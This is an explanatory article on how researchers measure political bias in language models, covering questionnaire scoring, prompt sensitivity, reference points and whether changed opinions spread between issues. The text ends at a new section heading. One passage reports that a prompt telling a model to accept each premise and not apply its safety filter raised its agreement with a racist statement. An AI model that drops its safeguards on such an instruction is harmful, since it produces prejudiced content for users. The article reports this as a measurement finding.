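# Measuring political bias in language models, and whether linked political opinions move together

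## What political bias in a language model means

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models, and people ask them about political issues such as taxes and border control. Political bias is a systematic tendency to favour one political side, either in the opinions a model's answers express or in how it handles requests from each side. Researchers test for it with political questionnaires and writing tasks, and they have mostly found a lean to the left.

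Suppose a developer makes a model more conservative on taxes, so that its answers favour cutting rates on top incomes instead of raising them. The model may or may not also have turned against immigration. Among people, the two opinions often go together, so one is a fair basis for guessing the other. Political scientists use the word *constraint* for how well one opinion predicts another. Surveys of voters can't show whether a model's opinions are linked in the same way.

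Whether a model's political opinions move together matters to auditors, who have time for only a limited number of questions. If they do, a few questions about taxes will reveal a change across all topics. If they don't, an auditor who asks only about taxes could miss a shift in the model's answers on asylum. A company that adapts a model for a client worries instead that a narrow change has spread to topics the client never mentioned.

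The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires US federal agencies that buy a language model to write two principles into the contract, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies may ask the vendor for the results of bias tests and ask a reseller to disclose any fine-tuning or standing instructions it has added. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued guidance on the two principles for its own purchases.

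### Where a model's opinions come from

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles, many of them about politics. The resulting base model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers then train it on example conversations, and after that on human preferences. People compare answers, and the training makes answers like the ones they preferred more likely.

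Political opinions can enter a language model at every stage of training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open models and sorted the documents by political leaning. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in pretraining and 4.5 to 6.3 in the later stages. Their classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

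Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, attribute more of the bias to the later stages of training. They gave American survey questions to three models before and after instruction and preference training, and scored the answers on a scale where the average strong Democrat is near −3 and the average strong Republican near +4. On the 2022 questions, two of the three base models scored close to the centre, and the third was already on the liberal side. After the additional training, all three scored close to the strong Democrats, and one of them, Qwen 2.5, had moved 3.4 points.

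These results are not fully consistent. Ceron and colleagues could follow only one model, OLMo 3, through all its training stages, and they found that its base version already leaned in the same directions as the later versions, but more weakly. A likely explanation is that base models answer erratically, and erratic answers average out near the middle whatever the lean of the training text. Both teams agree that later training makes the lean stronger.

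Some developers also train their models directly on how to handle politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company rewards its model during training for answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

There are several ways to change what a finished model writes. The easiest is to change the prompt, the text a user gives the model to respond to. Companies usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies to every conversation, in front of it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, which alters the stored numbers that determine its output. Researchers can also read political information from the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, or add something to them while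 the model is writing.

### Four meanings of political bias

The developer's colleague predicted a change in the model's *stance* on immigration. A stance is the position an answer takes on one political issue. An ideology is a set of stances that tend to go together, such as the liberal or the conservative set. Most people use "political bias" to mean a model's stated stances. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, asked 43 models survey questions on abortion, immigration and other topics and found that most leaned left or centre-left. An overall lean can hide differences between issues. When Aldahoul and colleagues broke their results down by issue, Mistral Large, a French model, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Ceron and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for results like these because readers tend to take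 it to mean a fault that needs correcting.

Unequal treatment of requests from left and right is something else, and a model can show it without stating any opinion. Anthropic's illustration is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs in defence of one position and offers only bullet points for the opposing one. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write news articles, editorials and reports for and against positions on 14 topics, and used another language model to grade whether the two sides got equally good help. The grader marked 14.5% of the pairs as unequal, and immigration was among the three worst topics, with gender and climate change. When the help was lopsided it nearly always favoured the supporting side. Nobody had asked these models what they thought of immigration. (The share of unequal pairs depends on the grader, and two others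 gave different figures, but all three picked out the same topics.)

Political bias can also mean the slant that readers perceive. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they placed almost every model's answer on the left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall caution that perception is one criterion among several, and DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide good evidence for that caution in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT, some after reading a short warning that its training data favoured the other party. The warning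 made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to call ChatGPT biased against their side, although everyone talked to the same model with the same instructions.

Finally, people use the phrase for prejudice against social groups. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that GPT-4 and its predecessor produced only flattering words, such as "brilliant", when asked openly about African Americans. When given text in African American dialect that didn't mention race, the same models associated the speaker with words such as "lazy". A model's decisions can also show bias that its answers to direct questions don't. In simulations, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found significant bias in GPT-4o's answers to direct questions in 1 of 12 cases, but when the model acted as people from different social groups, their decisions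 differed significantly by group in 11 of the 12. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), psychologists make a similar distinction in people between explicit bias, which covers attitudes a person can report, and implicit bias, which covers automatic associations that only indirect tests detect.

American politicians who complain about biased AI often mean different things by bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that Donald Trump and Elon Musk object to "woke" answers, a complaint about the stances models take, while prominent Democrats have objected that models reproduce prejudice against groups. A company could fully address either complaint without addressing the other.

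A model can also show one of the other kinds of bias without showing the rest. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94% for even-handed treatment of paired requests. Aldahoul and colleagues, who asked models to answer as American voters, put the newer Claude 4.6 Sonnet near the average weak Democrat, making it one of the most conservative models they tested. The model versions and set-ups differ, so this is a loose comparison, but a model can lean left on a questionnaire and still write equally good essays for both parties. Likewise, the model with the new tax stance might give less help to people who want to argue for open borders while its own answers on immigration stay the same. Or its stance on immigration might harden while it assesses immigrants' job applications exactly as it did before. The colleague's prediction is only about the model's stances, not about how well it helps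 people or how it assesses them.

### The choice of reference point

Aldahoul and colleagues note that bias in statistics is the distance between an estimate and the true value. Politics has no agreed true value, so they conclude that "political bias" has no clear definition. Like most political scientists, they prefer to measure ideology as a pattern of positions. Anyone who still wants to call an answer biased has to compare it with a substitute for the true value. Common choices are the general public, the political parties, experts, and a rule of equal treatment.

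The same models can look more or less biased depending on whom they are compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues compared a group of models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and 60,000 voters. On the main party dimension in Congress, the models spread across most of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Most models agreed with Republican and Democratic appointees to the Supreme Court at similar rates, partly because so many of the court's cases end in unanimous or nearly unanimous rulings. Compared with the voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The questions also differed, and voting on a bill is a different task from answering a pollster, so the reference point doesn't explain all of the difference in results.

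Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found the same thing in Switzerland. On a questionnaire that candidates for parliament also fill in, leading models agreed most with the parties of the left. He then had the models vote on 48 real referendum proposals and compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. On these votes, most of the models agreed most with the parties of the centre and centre-right. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual referendum results 98% of the time, and Grok's matched 60% of the time. The 98% figure doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is perfectly neutral, because the majority's choice is itself political and some of the results may have been in the model's training text.

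Expert opinion is another possible standard, and it complicates the running example. DiGiuseppe and Robison took the consensus of academic economists as their standard and listed six popular beliefs that conflict with it, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that immigrants gain jobs at natives' expense. Of the people they first surveyed, 93% held at least one of the six. A model that always agreed with the economists would therefore be accurate by the experts' standard but out of step with the public, since it would contradict nearly everyone on at least one point. The federal memorandum requires both truth-seeking and neutrality, but it does not explain what a vendor should do when a factual answer pleases one party.

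Treating political positions equally requires no view about where the centre lies, but it does require deciding which positions deserve equal treatment. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) consider presenting all reasonable views and observe that people will disagree about what is reasonable. They also reject taking the middle position, which is as political as any other, and staying silent, which tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Refusing to answer looks neutral in a single case, but a system is biased if its refusals fall mainly on one side. They conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and that developers should choose an approximation and be open about its drawbacks.

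Companies that test their own models also have to choose a standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the company's own standard of objectivity, and its definition of bias combines stated opinions with unequal coverage and unjustified refusals. Amayuelas and colleagues avoid outside standards in one of their measures. They have a model write the case for a policy, the case against it and a neutral text, then calculate where the neutral text falls between the other two. This shows whether the position of a model's neutral text varies, but not whether the model is to the left or right of anyone else.

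Testing the prediction about immigration avoids part of this difficulty. The developer can ask the same questions before and after the tax change and use the model's earlier answers as the baseline, without knowing where the true centre is. The developer still needs an outside standard to call the new answers "conservative".

### Seeing two stances together and changing one of them

Researchers can look for a link between language models' opinions on taxes and immigration in two ways. One is to collect answers from many models and check whether those with conservative answers on taxes also give conservative answers on immigration. The other is to intervene by changing one model's stance on taxes and checking whether its stance on immigration changes too. If it does, researchers call this transfer.

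Opinions that are correlated in the survey of models may not move together in the intervention, because the correlation could have a common cause. For example, preference training could shift a model's answers on taxes and on immigration separately. The answers would then be correlated across models, even if changing a model's answers on one topic had no effect on its answers on the other.

Ceron and colleagues found that, across eight policy areas, the stances in the training documents correlated strongly with the stances of the models, with an average correlation of 0.88 (the maximum is 1). But they say this does not establish that changing the documents would change the models in proportion.

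The best-known public attempt to push a model to the right, by Elon Musk's company xAI, had mixed results. In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to xAI's chatbot, Grok, under system prompts that the company had used at different times, including an instruction to be "politically incorrect" (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*). By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). The gap between subject areas had also grown, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

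This is a reason not to assume that a model's stances all change together, but it doesn't test the colleague's prediction. xAI's instructions were broad and did not single out taxes, so they don't show what a change on taxes alone would do. A proper test would change only the model's stance on taxes and ask it the same immigration questions before and after.

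## How political questionnaires turn answers into a score

Many researchers give language models the Political Compass Test, a public online quiz of 62 statements about the economy, society, religion and sex. The Political Compass website introduced it in 2001 because a single left-right line describes economic views well enough but not social ones. The website gives the example of France's National Front, which is commonly called far right but has at times had economic policies to the left of the Socialists'. The test therefore has two axes. The economic axis runs from left (−10) to right (+10), and the social axis runs from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10).

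One statement is that economic globalisation should serve humanity rather than multinational companies. The respondent has to choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Every answer is worth a fixed number of points, and the website adds up the points for each axis to get the two coordinates.

### What each answer is worth

The website doesn't publish the points, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out. They filled in the test 372 times with random answers, recorded the resulting coordinates, and fitted a weighted sum to 322 of them. Their formula typically missed the official score by about 0.003 points on the 50 results they had held back.

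Eighteen of the statements affect the economic coordinate, and 43 others affect the social one. The remaining statement, about free markets and monopolies, affects neither. Debevc and colleagues tried all four answers to it on the website and got the same coordinates each time. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement, and the social coordinate by 0.47 points for a social statement. Multiplied by the number of statements, both come to about 20 points, the full length of an axis. An earlier reconstruction, which Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, has 17 economic and 45 social statements, so the two versions agree on nearly everything.

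Suppose the developer who made a model more conservative on taxes gives it this test before and after the change. No statement counts towards both axes, so if the social coordinate moves, the model must have changed its answers to social statements. But the test is a poor way to detect a change on immigration alone. A complete reversal on one social statement moves the coordinate by only about half a point, and small changes in the answers to the other 42 social statements can easily hide it.

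### Computing a coordinate from probabilities

Most early studies used forced choice: they told the model to pick one of the four answers and scored whatever it picked. Debevc and colleagues instead read off how likely the model was to give each answer. A language model computes a number for every possible next piece of text, and a higher number means that the piece is more likely to come next. After a statement and four options labelled A to D, the researchers take the numbers for the four letters, z₁ to z₄, and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1:

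pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

They multiply each probability by the points for that answer and add up the results. The example below uses an economic statement on which agreement counts as left-wing. The gap between the two extreme answers is about average for an economic statement, and the other figures are invented.

| Answer | Points | Probability | Points × probability |
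|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | +0.56 | 0.05 | +0.028 |
| Disagree | +0.28 | 0.15 | +0.042 |
| Agree | −0.28 | 0.50 | −0.140 |
| Strongly agree | −0.56 | 0.30 | −0.168 |
| Total | | 1.00 | −0.238 |

This statement moves the model 0.238 points to the left. If all 18 economic statements had the same effect, the economic coordinate would be 18 × −0.238, or about −4.3. Under forced choice, a model that always gave its most likely answer would choose "agree" 18 times and score about −5.0. The scores differ because the model also gives some probability to other answers, which forced choice doesn't record.

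Debevc and colleagues repeated the calculation under many set-ups and took the average. They tested eight models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. For each model they drew 300 combinations of eight features, including the language (14 of them), the wording of the instruction, the labels on the answers and their order. There were more than 130,000 possible combinations per model, so they used a sampling method that spreads the draws evenly, and each language came up about 21 times. They ran the tests at three levels of numerical precision. They reported separately how much of the spread in the results came from the model's uncertainty when the prompt stayed the same and how much came from its coordinate moving when the prompt changed.

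### Random answers and false moderates

A model that picks its answers at random has an expected score of (0, 0), but a single run can land far from that. Using their reconstructed points, Debevc and colleagues calculate that random answering produces a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, which means standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. On the economic axis, nearly one random run in three ends up more than two points from the centre, and about one in twenty ends up almost four points away or more. Someone who tested 50 random models once each should expect one to score −4 or further left. The economic score varies more than the social score because it depends on fewer statements, each with more weight.

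Language models also have non-political habits, such as favouring the first option or a particular letter. On the economic axis, a model that always chose the first option would score zero, because agreement counts as left-wing on nine statements and as right-wing on the other nine. But 12 of the social statements are scored in one direction and 31 in the other. Debevc and colleagues report that the same model would score about (0, +4.36) overall, which looks like a clear authoritarian lean.

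To remove this effect, they present the options in four arrangements: as they stand, with the answers in reverse order, with the letters in reverse order, and with both reversed. A model that always takes the first option then says "strongly disagree" in half of the arrangements and "strongly agree" in the other half, and the points cancel out. The same goes for a model that always picks the letter A. (It doesn't work for a model that always picks the word "agree", wherever it appears.)

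The correction also gives a model that ignores the statements a score of (0, 0), the same score a real moderate would get. The smallest Gemma model, with one billion parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts), scored close to the centre even when the researchers told it to play a political extremist. Its individual answers don't look moderate, since its most likely answer was one of the two "strongly" options on nearly 80% of the statements. Those strong answers pointed in both directions equally often, so they cancelled out. Debevc and colleagues found that 50% of the model's most likely answers fell on the left or libertarian side, which is what guessing would produce. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was about 70% on both axes.

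The same caution applies to base models, which answer erratically. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), base models scored near the centre when the results of three political tests were averaged, but three other methods in the same report found that they leaned very mildly left. A score near zero therefore needs a second check, such as a count of left and right answers, before anyone calls the model moderate.

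### Other instruments and their reference points

A score of zero on the Political Compass doesn't represent the average opinion of any population, even if the model reads the statements carefully. As far as Debevc and colleagues can tell, the website has barely changed the statements or the points given for each answer since 2001, and some issues that divided people then no longer do. Other instruments compare models with a more definite reference point.

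Researchers can use **opinion polls** to compare a model with the public. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA question set from 1,498 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the model's probabilities for the answers with the percentages of people who chose them, among the whole public and in 60 groups such as Democrats or people over 65. They calculated how many steps along the list of answers the model's probabilities would have to move, on average, to match the people's percentages. They then divided this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose there are four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second is one step away out of a possible three, so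 it scores 0.67, while a model that always picks the last scores 0.

Text-davinci-003, one of the OpenAI models tested, scored 0.72 for similarity to liberals' answers and 0.68 for similarity to conservatives'. This lean is small compared with the model's distance from every group. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. This is partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while people within real groups disagree. A model can therefore lose points even if it always gives the most popular answer. The lean also depended on the topic, and on religion text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

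**Voting-advice questionnaires** compare a model with parties or candidates. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which a federal agency has published for major elections since 2002, had 38 statements in 2025. Wahl-O-Mat ranks the parties by how closely their positions match the user's answers, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). When *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) gave ChatGPT the Swiss equivalent, smartvote, seven of the 12 closest candidates belonged to the Green Liberals, a party that combines environmental policy with market economics, or to its youth wing. Because the result depends on who is standing, the same opinions would have produced a different match in a country without such a party.

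**Parliamentary votes** show what parties do rather than what they tell voters. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, since the preamble tends to argue for it, and told the models to vote for or against (abstaining was also allowed on the Spanish motions). Experts had rated the parties on an economic axis and a cultural axis that includes immigration. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes to score the models on the same axes.

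The models scored on the centre-left of Dutch economic politics, near the social-liberal party D66 and the combined Green and Labour party. On the cultural axis, they were far from those parties and closer to the Christian Democrats. This result is interesting for the running example because it separates economic views from views on matters like immigration. It may be partly an artefact, because most of the models were small and unsure of their votes, and erratic votes probably move a model's score towards the middle here, as they do on the Compass. A direct count of matching votes put the models closest to left-wing parties and furthest from the anti-immigration PVV and Forum for Democracy.

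Chen and colleagues also attributed the same motions to different parties. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported a motion less when it was attributed to a right-wing party. A questionnaire that never names a party can't detect this unequal treatment.

**Theory-based item sets** start from a definition of ideology. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) follow political scientists who define it as a set of connected and stable ideas. Under this definition, a model that argues for both sides has no ideology to measure. Faulborn and colleagues took political statements from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used and documented for decades, and added those of the Political Compass for comparison. They labelled each statement left or right and economic or cultural, and wrote an opposite version of it. The models answered mostly in free text, and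 a separate program classified the 88,110 responses as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

A model's net agreement with the left is the share of left-wing statements it agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and its net agreement with the right is calculated the same way. Its score is its net agreement with the right minus its net agreement with the left, divided by two, which gives a number from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For example, a model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a net agreement of 0.5 with the left. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its net agreement with the right is −0.3, and its score is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so a habit of agreeing can't make it look left-wing or right-wing, but can make it look moderate.

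Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass exaggerated the left lean of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The two sets of statements ranked the 11 models similarly but not identically. Loaded wording is one reason for the difference. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Compass statement that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect support from society, which counts as right-wing, and with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Both statements are about welfare, so a test that included only one of them would have given the wrong idea of the model.

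### The left-libertarian finding

Researchers began giving ChatGPT political tests within weeks of its release in November 2022. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) lists the early results. Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT at around (−7, −5) on the Political Compass in January 2023, and a month later Rozado got about (−5, −5) for a closely related model. Random answers would almost never produce scores like these on both axes. Hartmann and colleagues also used 630 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and found that ChatGPT agreed most with the Greens in Germany and the Netherlands. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) notes that 14 of the 15 tests Rozado gave ChatGPT showed a lean to the left.

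The same result soon appeared in other companies' models. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 tests to 24 chat models. On most of the tests, most of the models scored left of centre. GPT-4 was a partial exception, since Faulborn and colleagues later found it close to the middle.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with the early ones, though the size of the lean varies widely. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports (−8.38, −8.10) for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, close to the left-libertarian corner of the Compass. Debevc and colleagues got −2.73 on the economic axis for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, averaged over all their set-ups. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the larger versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse were more left-libertarian than the smaller ones. The German study *Large Means Left* (2025), which used the Wahl-O-Mat, also concluded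 that the lean grows with model size.

Larger models may appear more left-wing because they hold more left-wing positions, or just because they are better at answering the questions, which makes visible a lean that was always there. Debevc and colleagues warn against assuming the first explanation, because the answers from their smallest Gemma model contained no measurable lean, which makes it a bad baseline for the larger ones.

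The lean also appears in tests without fixed answers. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) looked at which arguments models made in written answers. It placed all eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4, in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Compass. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play scenarios and a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), on which Claude scored about 25, Gemini 28 and GPT 29.

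Grok is the model on which studies disagree most. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations group it with the left-leaning majority, while others classify it as the only right-leaning model in their sample. In *PoliticsBench* it scored −8, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. But its scores varied almost four times as much between scenarios as GPT's did, so here too an average near the centre is a poor guide to the individual answers.

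A different reference point can make the lean disappear. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 election issues and compared them with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. For instance, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives Grok a score of −0.46 (opposed) on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five average +0.83. The Swedish centre may lie further left than the Compass's zero. The models also wrote texts instead of picking answers, and GPT in particular often stayed neutral, so these results don't contradict the lean found with the Compass.

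Some political differences between models don't fit on a left-right scale. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 mostly international issues. DeepSeek's model was the only one to answer that China respects the rights of its minorities and is justified in its claims in the South China Sea. A model that gave those answers could get the same Political Compass coordinates as one that gave the opposite answers.

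## How the wording, the language and the asker change the score

The same model can get very different scores on the same questionnaire. Its score can change when the tester rewords the instruction, translates the statements or mentions their own politics. This makes it hard for a developer to tell whether a change in the model's views on taxes has spread to immigration, because a difference between two tests may come from how they were given.

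### Separating signal from noise

To find out why a model's score varied across their 300 set-ups of the Political Compass Test, Debevc and colleagues used a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is the model's coordinate on one axis, and s is the set-up. Var(C | s) is the variance of the coordinate across repeated tests in one set-up, with answers sampled according to the model's probabilities. Its average over all set-ups is the part of the total variance that comes from the model's uncertainty. E[C | s] is the model's average coordinate in one set-up, and the variance of these averages across set-ups is the part that comes from sensitivity to the prompt.

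Suppose a tester uses two wordings equally often. The model averages −3 on the economic axis with one wording and −1 with the other, so its overall average is −2. Its scores vary around each wording's average with a variance of 2.25. Uncertainty contributes that 2.25 to the total variance, and prompt sensitivity contributes 1, because each wording's average lies one point from −2. The total variance is 3.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.8 points. A tester who used only the first wording could repeat the test a thousand times and estimate its −3 average very precisely, but wouldn't learn that the other wording gives −1.

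Debevc and colleagues then divided the prompt sensitivity into the parts explained individually by the features they had varied, such as language and option order, and a remainder. Uncertainty was larger on the economic axis, where each statement carries more weight, but the remainder was smaller there, so the two axes were about equally noisy.

They compared this noise with a signal, which they define as how far apart a model's average coordinates lie when they tell it to play different political roles. The signal was stronger in larger models, especially in the Gemma family. The noise was still there in the larger models, but real differences stood out more clearly against it. (Noise also weakens the correlations that researchers find between models' opinions on different issues.)

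### Why the likeliest answer hides uncertainty

Many testers try to remove the uncertainty by always taking the model's most likely answer. The same prompt then gives the same score every time, but the score becomes more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

Suppose "agree" scores −0.28 points on a statement and "disagree" scores +0.28. A model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, and a slight rewording swaps the two probabilities. A score that weights each answer by its probability moves only from −0.006 to +0.006, but a score based on the most likely answer jumps from −0.28 to +0.28.

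Debevc and colleagues checked this by recalculating the scores of their four largest models at different temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers, and at zero the model always gives the most likely one. The total noise stayed roughly the same at every temperature, but at low temperatures less of it appeared as uncertainty and more as prompt sensitivity. This shift was large in the Qwen models and small in the Gemma models, perhaps because the Gemma models already gave the same answer to a given prompt almost every time.

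Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected the scores of four small open models, while temperature and similar settings had little effect. This fits the result for the larger models, since temperature mostly changes where the noise appears rather than how much there is.

### The size of each effect

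Language was one of the most influential features in the tests by Debevc and colleagues, and often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move the scores about as much as French or German, so the amount of training text in a language doesn't seem to explain the shifts. The models didn't appear to have a separate political outlook for each language, since a model told to answer as a left-libertarian scored closer to that corner than to the opposite one whatever the language. The researchers suspect that the shifts come from translation and from each language's effect on the answer probabilities, but they can't rule out some cultural adaptation because they varied the language without varying the asker's country.

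Other changes moved the scores further:

| Change to the test | Effect in compass points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Using a different language | Often 0.5 to 0.8 | Debevc and colleagues |
| Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" a statement instead of for its "perspective" | 2.4 to the left, 1.7 towards authoritarian | *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* |
| Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of how it "perceives" a statement | 1.7 to the left, 2.5 towards libertarian | *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* |
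| Telling a chat model to accept each statement's premise | 0.6 to 3.1 towards authoritarian | Debevc and colleagues |
| Letting Qwen 3 reason and write an answer before it picks an option | 1.9 to the left, 1.5 towards libertarian | Debevc and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The language figure is a typical shift across 14 languages, while the two wording figures are for pairs the researchers chose as examples from ten wordings. The last row is based on only 12 matching prompts per model. In a larger comparison, in which Qwen 3 wrote an answer first both with and without reasoning, reasoning moved the economic coordinate left by only 0.33 points.

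The instruction to accept the premise also told the model not to apply a safety filter. On a scale of 0 to 3, it raised agreement with the statement that "our race" has many superior qualities by 1.32 on average. Few testers would use such an instruction, but it shows that one sentence in the prompt can change a model's score by more than many published differences between models. By contrast, lower numerical precision, which developers use to run models more cheaply, hardly affected the scores of the larger models.

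### The objection to forced choice

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* raised the more basic objection in 2024 that forced choice creates opinions a model wouldn't otherwise express. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten told the model to pick one of the four answers. The 2024 study gave ten models the statements and options without that instruction. Neither version of GPT-4 picked an option for any statement. The model that picked one most often, a version of Mistral 7B, still failed to do so about a quarter of the time.

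The researchers read 100 answers that didn't fit the format. Of these, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals. The researchers then tried stronger instructions, including a threat that the tester would lose their job if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 then usually picked an option, while GPT-4 still almost never did. The Llama 2 models picked an option when plainly instructed to, but stopped doing so when the prompt included threats.

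The side a model takes when a tester has to force it to choose is weak evidence of what it would write for an ordinary user. The forced answers also depended on the wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. When GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model had to argue for a clear position in free text, each switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the statements, and never switched the other way. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right.

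Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant with all ten wordings of the multiple-choice prompt, although the size of their lean varied. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on similar grounds, citing Rozado's finding that different tests agree on the direction of the lean. It also argues that fixed answers give a consistent basis for large comparisons.

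Later evidence on the forced-choice format is mixed. According to *GYROval* (2026), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' forced-choice answers became almost random after they corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural differences without forced choice. Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent across formats.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers in newer models, using ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In the seven models that anyone can download, scores from the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale 71% of the time. Forced multiple-choice questions are therefore a reasonable way to compare a model before and after a change, provided that the format stays the same,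 but a poor way to predict what the model will write when it can answer freely.

### Loaded terms

The wordings in the 2024 study meant the same thing and had no political slant, but real questions often have one. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same question in two versions, each using terms that one political side prefers. For example, one version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". All ten models moved towards the side whose terms the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

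The effect of loaded terms varied by topic and by model. It was smallest for immigration, at 0.28 points, and largest for the war in Gaza, at 1.10. In multiple-choice answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna landed on opposite sides of the issue for the two versions in 20.9% of pairs. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this happened in less than 1% of pairs.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested questions that contained a political assumption, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services. These questions had a larger effect, of 1.14 points. But the opposing versions made different claims, so a model could agree with both without changing its stance on policy.

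### The identity of the asker

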